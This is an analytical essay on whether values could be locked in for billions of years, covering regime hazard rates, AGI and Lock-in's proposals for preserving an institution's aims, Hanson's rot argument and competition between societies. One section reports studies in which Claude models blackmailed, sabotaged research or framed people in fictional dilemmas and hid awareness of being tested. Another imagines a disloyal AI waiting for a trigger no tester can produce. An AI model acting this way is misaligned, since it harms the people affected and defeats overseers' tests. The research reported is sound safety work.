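New technology has changed values by favouring some ways of life over others. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This process would end at technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could become harmless earlier, if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it. However, they expect AGI to speed up technological and social change, perhaps so much that a single year would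 bring a great deal of turmoil. The hazard rate could therefore rise sharply before it fell.

They divide rebellions into those in which a government's essential supporters join in or stand aside, and those that succeed even though these supporters stay loyal. Replacing soldiers and police with reliably loyal AI would prevent the first kind, and a large enough power advantage over the rebels would prevent the second. Both safeguards depend on the AI staying loyal.

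Natural disasters are the easiest cause to dismiss. A government that kept copies of everything it needs in many places could recover from any local disaster. Disasters big enough to threaten all of civilisation are rare, and according to *AGI and Lock-in* the main threat from them is dust that would block the sun for a few years. A society with other sources of energy could survive that.

The three authors say their list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and Scheffer and colleagues suggest some additions. They distinguish the events that end a state, such as conquests, coups and droughts, from the slower processes that leave it unable to withstand them. Their candidates for the slower processes are environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Someone who expects lock-in could answer that inequality endangers a government only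 if unhappy people can act against it, but that answer doesn't apply to complexity, which might cause an automated state to fail in ways nobody intended.

### Would an ageless dictator have stayed in power?

*AGI and Lock-in* reports that the economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In *What the Future Holds*, on the blog Bet On It, he describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. Their system lasts only if they find reliable successors, but as long as free countries exist, potential successors must have contact with those countries or the state will fall dangerously far behind. What they see abroad then destroys their faith in the system. A ruler who never died would avoid the dilemma. Caplan gave an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia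 in 2018.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of losing power, to a database of political leaders. Removing the effect of ageing added only four years to authoritarian leaders' average of about 12 years in power. Relatively few of them die at home in bed, and most lose power to ambitious people in their own circle.

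Evidence on what happens after a dictator's death seems at first to support Sandberg. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that in 87% of cases the regime was still in place through the following year. Their summary for Good Authority adds that coups took place in the year of the death in only 6% of cases, compared with 32% when autocrats left power in other ways. They attribute this to regime insiders, who want to keep their privileges and so have good reason to agree on a successor.

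But a regime can survive while its ideology changes. The Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died in 1976, so China counts as stable by this measure, yet within a few years Deng Xiaoping had begun to dismantle Mao's economic system. Caplan's claim about succession and Sandberg's model could both be right, because the claim is about ideology and the model measures how long leaders keep their jobs.

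They disagree about Stalin, and the averages don't help much with his case. Sandberg's figure covers every kind of authoritarian leader, and most of them never had Stalin's control over possible rivals. The data also include no ageless rulers, so we can't tell from them whether one ageless dictator in fifty would stay in power for a thousand years.

We can compare the two estimates by turning them into hazard rates and assuming, for simplicity, that the rates are constant. (Sandberg said that the risk is actually high for new dictators, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later slowly rises.) Sandberg's average of 16 years in power means a rate of about 1 in 16 per year. Caplan's 80% chance of surviving the 65 years from 1953 to 2018 means about 1 in 290, almost exactly the rate for Ciliberti's empires. The chance of ruling for another century is about 0.2% at Sandberg's rate and 71%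 at Caplan's, so the disagreement matters for the next hundred years. It makes no difference over a billion years, because both rates are millions of times too high for survival that long to be likely.

Ageing affects citizens as well as rulers. In a democracy, new generations with different views replace older ones, and Sandberg's estimate doesn't cover this turnover. Sandberg thought longer lives might entrench professors more than dictators, but said that tests of whether science advances "one funeral at a time" had produced mixed results.

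### Washing out and cooling glass

Philosophers call a more general version of the sceptic's argument "washing out". On this view, the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade or cancel out, so there is no point in trying to improve the far future. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this one of the most common objections to such work. People who raise it often make an exception for human extinction, because extinction would last.

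MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the probability that our region would stay empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly change who lives here. Unless humans would do better than their replacements, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seemed.

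This is a good reply to people who make an exception for extinction, but someone who thinks that everything washes out, extinction included, can accept it. MacAskill answers them by comparing history to a roulette wheel and to a ball that rolls over hills until it settles in a valley. These comparisons show that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that history is slowing down. We expect a roulette ball to stop because we know about friction, and the lifespans of empires contain no obvious sign of anything similar. MacAskill's evidence for something like friction is his list of future developments, such as rulers who don't die and the ability to choose the values of the next generation. The argument depends on these developments, and the comparisons give us no further reason to expect them.

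In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses another image, comparing society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon cool and set. His historical example is China, where many schools of philosophy competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the time of the Song dynasty, the culture had become much harder to change. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity".

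Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that MacAskill never offers a way to measure plasticity. MacAskill describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous in places, which fits badly with the claim that it is unusually open. Schliesser also notes that historians call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. Ideas flourished when no empire controlled China, so anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and protect diversity. He thinks MacAskill gives technology the main role and largely ignores institutions. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones.

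The complaint about measurement seems right. The databases of states don't solve the problem, since they record how long governments lasted, not how easily anyone could have changed a society's values. The point about the Warring States suggests that rigidity followed political unification, and the unification of 221 BCE did create the office of emperor, which lasted until 1911. If a world government had a similar effect, MacAskill's fear would be reasonable, even if he has the cause wrong.

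Schliesser's other main criticism is that the argument presupposes something close to world peace, because in *AGI and Lock-in* Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine most of the great powers agreeing to set up a permanent institution. They use that agreement to show that stability is feasible, and a single victorious power might achieve stability without it. But the criticism still counts against the claim that lock-in is *likely*, until somebody gives a reason to expect either the agreement or the victory.

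### How much the old rates should count

The earlier example of a 10% chance that the hazard rate is practically zero works for other odds and other rates too. Let *p* be the probability that technology has removed the causes of past change and left some future government with a rate *h*₀ close to zero. Otherwise it has the historical rate *h*₁. Its chance of lasting *T* years is then

S(T) = p · exp(−h₀T) + (1 − p) · exp(−h₁T).

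The table uses a *p* of 10% and Ciliberti's rate of 1 in 298.

| Years | Chance of lasting that long at the historical rate | Chance of lasting that long on the mixture | Probability that the rate is near zero, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 37% | 43% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 13% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 0.004% | 10% | 99.96% |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 10% | effectively 100% |

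After about 3,000 years the historical rate no longer affects the result. Replacing 1 in 298 with 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 would leave the bottom row unchanged, so a billion-year forecast depends almost entirely on *p*. But "near zero" has to mean well below one in a billion per year.

History does limit what *p* can mean. If one in ten ancient states had been nearly permanent, many of them would still exist, and hardly any do. So *p* has to be the chance that new technology makes a new, permanent kind of government possible, not the chance that a familiar kind turns out to be permanent. Two people can disagree about that chance while agreeing on every date in Kemp's database. Observing how long governments last would settle the disagreement only slowly, because on these numbers even a government that had lasted 300 years would probably still be the ordinary kind.

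A *p* of 10% gives lock-in a probability of 10% only if *p* already includes the chance that somebody builds such a government, and even 10% is hard to reach. Suppose that all five causes (invasion, death, new technology, rebellion and natural disaster) have to disappear, each independently of the others. Each would need about a 63% chance of disappearing, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. The same technology might remove several causes together, which would make 10% easier to reach. But removing most of them isn't enough. If all five had contributed equally to the historical rate and four vanished, the remaining one would still end half of all governments within about 1,000 years.

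## Could an institution keep the same aims for billions of years?

Even if all five of those causes disappeared and no outsider could threaten the institution, its aims might still change slowly from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman spend much of *AGI and Lock-in* on this problem. They propose that an institution store its aims in digital minds, correct errors in the data, keep copies in many places and restart an unchanged original mind to judge new cases. As a last resort, it could forbid any inquiry that might change its aims.

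All of this assumes that somebody can build AGI that shares the institution's aims. Nobody has solved this "alignment problem", but the three authors think that solving a fairly easy version of it would be enough. The AI would only need to be human-level, and it wouldn't have to keep up with less careful designs, because a dominant institution could ban those. The builders could therefore use very slow and expensive methods. The AI's aims would also only have to be close to the founders'. Founders might well prefer passing on their aims once to an AI, slightly inaccurately, to passing them on again to every generation of their descendants.

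### Storing aims in minds

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman want to preserve minds as well as texts, because a mind can answer questions that the drafters of a written constitution never thought of. One option is to emulate a founder's brain and ask the emulation what it thinks. But people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of the same founder might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. People's values also change as they age, go hungry, give in to social pressure or hear a new argument.

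The paper therefore puts more weight on newly designed AI. Before taking charge, the AI could spend a long time asking the founders how they would apply their principles in difficult cases. It could also keep a huge amount of data about them and use it to predict what they would have thought about later questions. Once the founders had died, though, nobody could check those predictions. If they lived forever, the institution could ask them directly, but their views might have changed.

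### Copies and repairs

Unlike a tape recording, digital data doesn't have to get slightly worse each time someone copies it. A bit is either 0 or 1, so a computer that finds a wrong bit can correct it exactly. The simplest way to do this is to store several copies of each bit and use the majority value.

In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about 8 quadrillion bits) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of an error. A co-author calculated an answer using a failure rate quoted for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer stored three copies of each bit and reset all three to the majority value every day, the petabyte would still have a million or so errors by the end.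 With five copies and the same daily reset, the petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

This doesn't protect against fires or earthquakes, so the proposal adds five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its data on any given day and each restored within a day. The chance that at least one site has the data at all times is then about 99.96%. This requires 25 times the original storage and a civilisation that keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. That would be a heavy burden for every file in existence, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

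Errors could also build up over the long computation needed to run a mind. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann described a remedy, which is to split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

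The same reasoning applies to whole minds. Imagine that an institution keeps eleven copies of the mind that holds its aims. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of becoming corrupted without anyone noticing, and once a year the majority repairs the rest. If the failures are independent, the institution loses its aims only when six or more copies fail in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, so the yearly chance is about

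462 × 0.001⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Over a billion years, this adds up to about 5 in 10 million. But if there is also a 1 in 100 million chance each year of something that corrupts every copy at once, the chance of lasting a billion years falls to about 1 in 22,000, the same as for a government facing that yearly risk of a fatal attack.

| Number of copies | Chance of keeping a sound majority for a billion years, if all failures are independent | The same, with a shared failure of 1 in 100 million per year |
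|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 480 million |
| 7 | 97% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 11 | 99.99995% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 101 | effectively 100% | 1 in 22,000 |

Adding copies beyond seven barely changes the last column. For an even chance of survival, the shared failure rate alone could be no higher than the earlier limit of 7 in 10 billion per year, however many copies there are. The argument from redundancy therefore depends on how independently the copies fail.

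Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not the damage when a meteor hits a computer, so they want copies kept at many sites. Large accidents also tend to be obvious, and when it's clear which copies are damaged, one good copy is enough to restore the others. But using many sites doesn't protect against a flaw in software that every site runs, or a bad update that the institution sends to all of them. The repair system is also a shared risk, since a program that can overwrite any copy could overwrite them all with the same mistake.

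### How aims change without any copying errors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could preserve aims such as ensuring that future decisions are democratic. Suppose its charter gives each person one vote, and a citizen later makes a million digital copies of herself. The charter hasn't changed, but someone has to decide whether each copy counts as a person, and two honest judges could give different answers that lead to very different societies.

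Learning could also change the judges. An AI that runs an institution has to keep learning facts and skills. If its aims were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change, the institution would only have to protect that file. But humans seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions, habits and ways of thinking, and AGI might do the same. Experience that makes an AI better at its job could then also change its aims. One author confirmed in the online discussion that they had mostly been imagining this harder case.

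Their main remedy is to start a copy of the AI exactly as it was at the founding whenever an unfamiliar or dangerous question comes up. The institution tells the copy what it needs to know and asks it for a decision. Whoever briefs the copy could influence its answer, so they also suggest starting several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the question.

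AIs that do routine work could regularly return to a well-tested state, before they had time to drift. Some work, like research, takes too long for this, but copies of the AI that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it and approve each new idea. They might not understand every step, but they could stop anything catastrophic. If some drift is random, the institution could also put the same question to many AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

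A restart removes all the drift since the founding, but not the drift that the briefing causes. After half a billion years, an original might need decades of study to understand the question. Learning more would improve its judgement but might also change its aims. Asking several originals helps only if they would go wrong in different ways. Identical minds have the same weaknesses, so an argument that misled one might mislead them all, a shared failure like the one in the table.

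A reader raised a version of this objection in the online discussion. A civilisation could commit itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs could then find an argument for a new design that appears to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument seems sound only because of a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's AIs share, the design could produce something else entirely. Nobody would have tampered with the stored aim, and everyone would believe they were following it.

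The author who replied broadly agreed. A civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values can repeat the process under many conditions and have many different minds review it, but how reliable that would be remains an open question. The author's best guess was that a competent civilisation that wanted the right answer would usually find it. That is reassuring about civilisations that are open to correction, but less relevant to one that wants to preserve a mistaken view.

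Tests could also miss disloyalty. An institution could simulate emergencies to see whether its AIs stay loyal, but a disloyal AI might wait for a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them together, even if nobody yet knew how to find them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising the AI closely whenever such an unusual signal appears, and developing tools that read its aims from its internal workings.

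If all this failed, an institution could ban the kinds of thinking that might change its aims. Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The author who described this arrangement called it a bad idea, but the argument only requires that it be possible. The reader doubted that it was, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. An institution could avoid this problem by also banning new technology, so that few unfamiliar questions arose.

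Stagnation is a good way for an institution to last millions of years, but a poor way to last tens of billions unless it develops space travel first. Plants and animals will probably die out on Earth 1–2 billion years from now as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably consume the planet about 6 billion years after that. An institution that stopped inventing things too early might never be able to leave Earth.

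If the institution spread beyond Earth, distant settlements couldn't vote with one another or correct each other quickly, so each would have to keep its aims on its own. The authors think enough error correction could make this work, with rules fixed in advance for settling any differences when settlements meet. But the risk that at least one drifts grows with the number of settlements. If 10,000 settled star systems each had a 7 in 10 billion chance per year of drifting, one of them would drift about every 140,000 years on average.

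The three authors call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't show that they have ruled out every source of change. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

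Their figure of at least 20% for a trillion-year society is also a judgement, not an estimate from any record of failures. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a society would need a yearly risk of failure of about 7 in 10 trillion. The lack of known objections is fairly weak evidence for stability over such a long time, because nobody has yet watched an institution run entirely by AI for even a decade.

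### Hanson on rot and modularity

In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that immortality isn't nearly enough to make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but he wrote that "it consistently rots".

The comparison with firms and nations is easier to answer, because an institution run by AGI wouldn't depend on people who come and go. The comparison with software supports Hanson's case better, because software has no members to replace either.

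Hanson argues in *Why Does Software Rot?* that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. A payroll program written for one country's tax law might collect hundreds of exceptions over the years, until nobody can change one without breaking another. In *More Than Death Fear Decay*, he contrasts such systems with cars and buildings, which owners can keep in nearly original condition by replacing worn parts, if they spend enough. The parts of a firm or a large program are rarely so easy to replace, because its whole structure changes as it adapts.

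Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, disagreed. He pointed out that some of the world's most important software has become more flexible with age, including Oracle's database and a Java programming interface that dates to at least 1998. He also complained that Hanson offered no mechanism for rot, though he accepted that more complex software seems harder to modify. Another of Hanson's readers argued, in *Can you think of exceptions?*, that human brains keep improving for decades as they take on new tasks, and decline only because their cells age.

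These are good reasons to doubt that adaptation always leads to decay, but they don't help the case for lock-in much, because the programs Lemire describes lasted by changing. The notes to a podcast interview with Hanson, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, mention languages and legal codes as things that may rot slowly or not at all. Even so, a system can avoid rot in Hanson's sense and still become something its founders wouldn't recognise. Latin, for example, kept working as a language while it turned into Italian, French and Spanish over the centuries.

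Resetting answers the rot objection better. An archived mind hasn't adapted to anything since the founding, so on Hanson's theory it shouldn't have rotted. But the institution would still need systems to connect that mind to a changing world, including sensors, machinery, translators and the AIs that write the briefings. Those systems would have to adapt, and they could rot.

Rot mainly threatens how well an institution works, rather than its aims. With no rivals, a clumsy institution might survive for a very long time. It would probably replace its worst systems eventually, though, and each replacement might fail to preserve its aims. If it introduced a new AI design every thousand years, it would introduce a million in a billion years. For an even chance that all of them kept the original aims, each one's chance of failure could be at most about 7 in 10 million.

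Hanson also objects to the idea, which he wrote that some people imagine, that AGI will have its values in a separate module that keeps them stable. He wrote that there are many good reasons to doubt this. He may be right, but *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on such a module. Resetting replaces the entire mind, so nobody has to find out which part contains the values. The objection is stronger against the simpler argument that an AI's aims will last because software can be copied exactly.

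Researchers have made some progress towards more modular AI. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described a way to confine potentially dangerous knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which its operators can then switch on or off. Separating a model's aims in this way may be much harder, since they affect nearly everything it does.

### Do trained values hold up in new situations?

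Today's AI models offer a limited test of whether values carry over from one setting to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put several versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in fictional dilemmas where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

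Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations were far less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader assessment.

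Other results show that the effects of training can be narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. Yet in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

The researchers also checked whether good behaviour survived further training. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The improvements lasted, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which those values already supported. A harder test would reward a model for behaviour that is unrelated to its values or conflicts with them, over a very long series of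 tasks.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The team has also moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding a model's mechanisms, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people may learn less from reading their reasoning.

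This matters for *AGI and Lock-in*, which expresses the hope that testers will be able to look inside an AI and see whether its aims have changed. Researchers have had some success at looking inside models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, their method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Catching this is useful because a model that can tell a test from real life might behave well only in the test. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and the team had to confirm its findings by other methods.

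This work covers a few generations of models in a limited set of situations, and it was not meant to show what an AI would value after a thousand years, let alone a billion. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their dilemmas does not guarantee safety elsewhere. The poor generalisation that Lindsey describes also does not show that stable aims are impossible, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are discussing what people could build with much more time and knowledge.

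We can estimate how much testing a billion-year claim would need. Suppose an institution's AI faces one decision per year that could make it abandon its aims. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per decision is below 7 in 10 billion, testers would need about 4.3 billion independent trials with no failures. A rich institution could probably simulate that many trials, but making them representative would be much harder, because they would have to include situations that won't arise for hundreds of millions of years.

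## Would competition defeat a society that pays to stay the same?

Even an institution that could solve all these problems would have to give up resources to do so. It would store extra copies, supervise its AIs, turn down promising new designs and watch for rebels. A government without rivals could keep this up almost indefinitely. Hanson argues that a government with rivals could not, because the rivals would put the same resources into growth or weapons.

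### What control costs

*Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* describes several ways control lowers output. Spies and censors could be doing other work, and restrictions on news also keep useful information from loyal subjects. Contact with foreigners helps unhappy subjects leave, plot with outsiders or learn that life is better elsewhere, so the government has a reason to close its borders and give up foreign trade.

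Hanson thought Karnofsky was picturing the digital world as a kind of afterlife, where nothing that people do helps keep it running. In the competitive em world that Hanson expects, ems do nearly all the work, including building and powering the computers they run on, and most have to work most of the time to earn enough to survive. Somebody would have to pay for a large world of ems who only played out a fixed story. A billionaire could already pay people to live out a fantasy on an island, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody wanted this enough to build even a tiny version.

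Resetting ems that do useful work would destroy their skills. Copies from generations ago would know how to work only with the equipment, firms and customers of their own time. Hanson accepts that technological change should eventually almost stop, but he expects working practices and relationships to keep changing after that. He also thinks each em would have a limited career before a younger, more flexible one replaced it. This would bring back the generational turnover that Karnofsky expected digital life to remove.

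Many of these costs come from ruling people who might rebel. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a server's owner could copy the most productive and least fussy ems, leaving the others with no bargaining power. The reader was worried about exploitation, but the point also weakens the cost argument. A ruler who staffed an entire economy with copies of one loyal, hard-working mind would need few spies. The loyal AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine would save money in the same way. Identical minds would share weaknesses that a rival might exploit, but that risk is different from the costs Hanson describes.

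### Slower growth, and the end of growth

Suppose two societies start out the same size. One grows by 2% a year. The other spends so much on control that it grows by only 1%. After 1,000 years, the size of the controlled society relative to its rival is

(1.01/1.02)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/19,000.

The controlled society would have little chance in a war. But it is about 21,000 times larger than when it started, and it can carry on as before if nobody attacks it. It would then lock in its own way of life, but only for a tiny share of civilisation.

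Growth can't go on like this for very long. At 2% a year, an economy would grow about 10⁸⁶ times larger in 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Invention has limits too. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that for most general kinds of task, the laws of nature probably allow one best method. As technology approaches that method, each improvement adds less.

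So the damage depends on how much growth is left, not on how many years it takes. Say that control lowers a society's growth rate by a fraction *c*, and that its rivals grow by a total factor *F* before growth ends. The controlled society grows by only *F*^(1 − *c*), so its size relative to theirs falls to

*F*^(−*c*).

| Total growth of the rivals | Control lowers the growth rate by 1% | By 10% | By 50% |
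|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| A millionfold | 87% | 25% | 0.1% |
| A trillionfold | 76% | 6% | 0.0001% |

The percentages in the table give the controlled society's final size relative to a rival that started at the same size. A society that gives up half its growth rate ends up tiny by comparison, while one that gives up a hundredth of it remains a serious power even after a trillionfold expansion. Hanson and Karnofsky in effect disagree about which column applies.

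What happens next depends on why growth ended. If inventions ran out and every society still held its own territory, the controlled society would eventually make the same discoveries and catch up, except for whatever it still spent on control. If that was a tenth of its output, it would have about 90% as much as the others for everything else. If growth ended because societies had raced to claim all the available resources, there would be no unclaimed resources left for it to catch up with. Each society would begin whatever followed with the share it held at the end of the race.

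A small disadvantage could still be fatal if societies kept taking territory from one another. Suppose that spending resources on control made a society lose one part in a million of its relative share each year. It would have 99.9% of its original share left after 1,000 years, 37% after a million years and effectively nothing after a billion. To keep half of it for a billion years, the society could lose no more than about 7 parts in 10 billion per year, the same limit as for the hazard rate.

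Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), gives another reason why the end of invention might favour selection. Wars change so much from one to the next that people criticise generals for always fighting the last one. While technology changes this fast, no set of institutions keeps an advantage long enough to drive out the others, but one could do so once technology stopped changing.

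Karnofsky expected the opposite, that technological maturity would make it easier to enforce an ideology and stay competitive. He is probably right that the disadvantages of having to retrain people and falling behind on research would shrink as change slowed. But a society without those disadvantages could still be outcompeted because of any small one that remained, as long as neither a common government nor secure borders had ended the competition.

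### Features that cost little

Karnofsky's best reply is that a society may have to give up almost nothing to keep some features. In the comments on *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, he called the complete reset an extreme case, meant partly to help people's intuitions. A virtual environment could instead reset everyone's mind but keep particular information, such as the results of research.

Stored research results don't replace experience, but the loss might be modest. If ems needed a year to retrain after each reset, and the government reset them every 50 years, they would lose about 2% of their working time. If that lowered the society's growth rate by 2%, it would still be about 58% as large as its rival after the rival had grown a trillionfold. Resets every two or three years would be ruinous.

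How much an ideology or status order disadvantages a society depends on what it prevents people from doing. A royal family that only performs ceremonies costs no more than the ceremonies, but one that reserves every senior military command for relatives may lose wars. An official creed about the afterlife could be almost no disadvantage, whereas one that restricts what physicists can conclude might slow research.

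Existing societies seem able to keep many preferences that make them less competitive. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and could probably become more competitive by relaxing the rules. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted a long time without any obvious competitive advantage.

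He doubts that this freedom will last. Incomes today are far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations. If economic growth slows and population growth doesn't, people could become poor again and have little left over for anything that doesn't help them survive. Hanson calls this exceptional period the "dreamtime". In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi notes that a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will soon go hungry, whereas Assadi's own opinions about Russian politics make almost no difference to his survival. He thinks it's debatable whether biological populations will catch up with economic growth, but digital minds could multiply very quickly, and that might happen without broad agreement.

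It is also hard to tell how much a custom weakens a society. Assadi describes hunters in Canada who used divination with bones to decide where to look for caribou. This made their choices random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. A reformer who abolished the ritual as a waste of time would have made the hunters less successful.

Hanson now holds a position that leaves some room for Karnofsky's. In *the past and future of good and evil* (2026), he writes that the only way to preserve anything unusual about our civilisation for long, such as open inquiry, is to mix it into "an adaptive cultural package". He made the same point about the colour purple in *On Evolved Values* (2021). People might make purple more common for a while, but if whatever makes them promote it also leaves them with fewer descendants than their rivals, purple will eventually decline. By the same reasoning,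 a creed that put its society at only a slight disadvantage could last a long time if that society were very good at everything else. The creed's supporters would then depend on that society's success, and could not attach the creed to just any way of life.

Even a feature that puts a society at no competitive disadvantage could disappear by chance. Suppose ten equally capable societies, each with its own creed and an equal share of the territory, win and lose ground at random. If this goes on long enough, one creed will hold all the territory, and each creed has a one in ten chance of being the one that does. Biologists call this process genetic drift. It would settle which creed civilisation held even if no one had spent resources to make that creed permanent, but an observer at the start could not have predicted which creed it would be.

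### Can every set of aims compete equally well?

Capable AI might make a much wider range of aims feasible. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses the idea that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence.

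The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, computers and weapons first, so they can behave identically until the very end, when one makes happiness and the other paperclips. If this is right, competition favours neither aim. Each would keep roughly the share of resources it had when AI took over the work, and the events that decided those shares would have permanent effects.

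This would hold only if everyone had access to equally capable AI and could make it loyal to one aim as easily as to another. The aims would have to concern what eventually happens to resources, not how people acquire them, and protecting an aim from drift would have to disadvantage every competitor about equally. The competition would also have to end, or at least ease off. If survival kept taking everything each side had, the machine could never spare any metal for paperclips, and its aim would survive without affecting anything.

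Christiano and another researcher, Wei Dai, debated the condition about loyalty at length in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Dai argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, and so will lose to an AI that pursues its own aims without such interference. He added that people might be unable to copy a rival's more complicated strategies because they couldn't understand them. Christiano answered that the owner could ask for something much broader than a specific business plan, such as influence that would be useful for many purposes. But he shared the worry that people might hand resources to an AI with different aims because doing so seemed wise at the time.

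Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* is mainly about what happens if AI is perfectly loyal. He thinks some aims could still be at a disadvantage. People who refuse to lie or steal may lose to those who will. People who want to protect frail biological humans have a weak point that an enemy can attack. Those who stop to think about what is worth doing may fall behind those who don't. A reader added that a race to launch space probes could make this last problem worse.

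His most extreme example is a "locust-like" value system, which values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy's resources would make a fleet 1% faster on its way to the next galaxy. The locusts would burn them and get there before the paperclip machine, which would keep the resources to make paperclips. The others couldn't negotiate with the locusts either. Both sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer to spend less, so they have a reason to make a deal, but locusts want the consumption that the deal would forbid.

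Carlsmith also mentions that some competitors may not care whether their values drift, and would save the resources needed to prevent it. A society that wants permanence does care, so it cannot make the same saving. Unlike a dominant institution, a society with independent rivals cannot ban their less careful AI designs. It has to match the performance of whatever they build or accept a smaller share. Storing many copies of a few crucial minds would still take few resources, but refusing to adopt better minds might put the society at a serious disadvantage.

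During the questions after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems. Almost any aim has some conceivable competitor that would beat it, but nobody may ever create that competitor. Another reader put the chance that defenders in space would have the advantage at perhaps 80%, so that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. These seem fair replies to the claim that good values will lose, but they help less in arguing for permanence, because rivals that don't mind drifting are much easier to imagine than locusts.

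### What competition would select for

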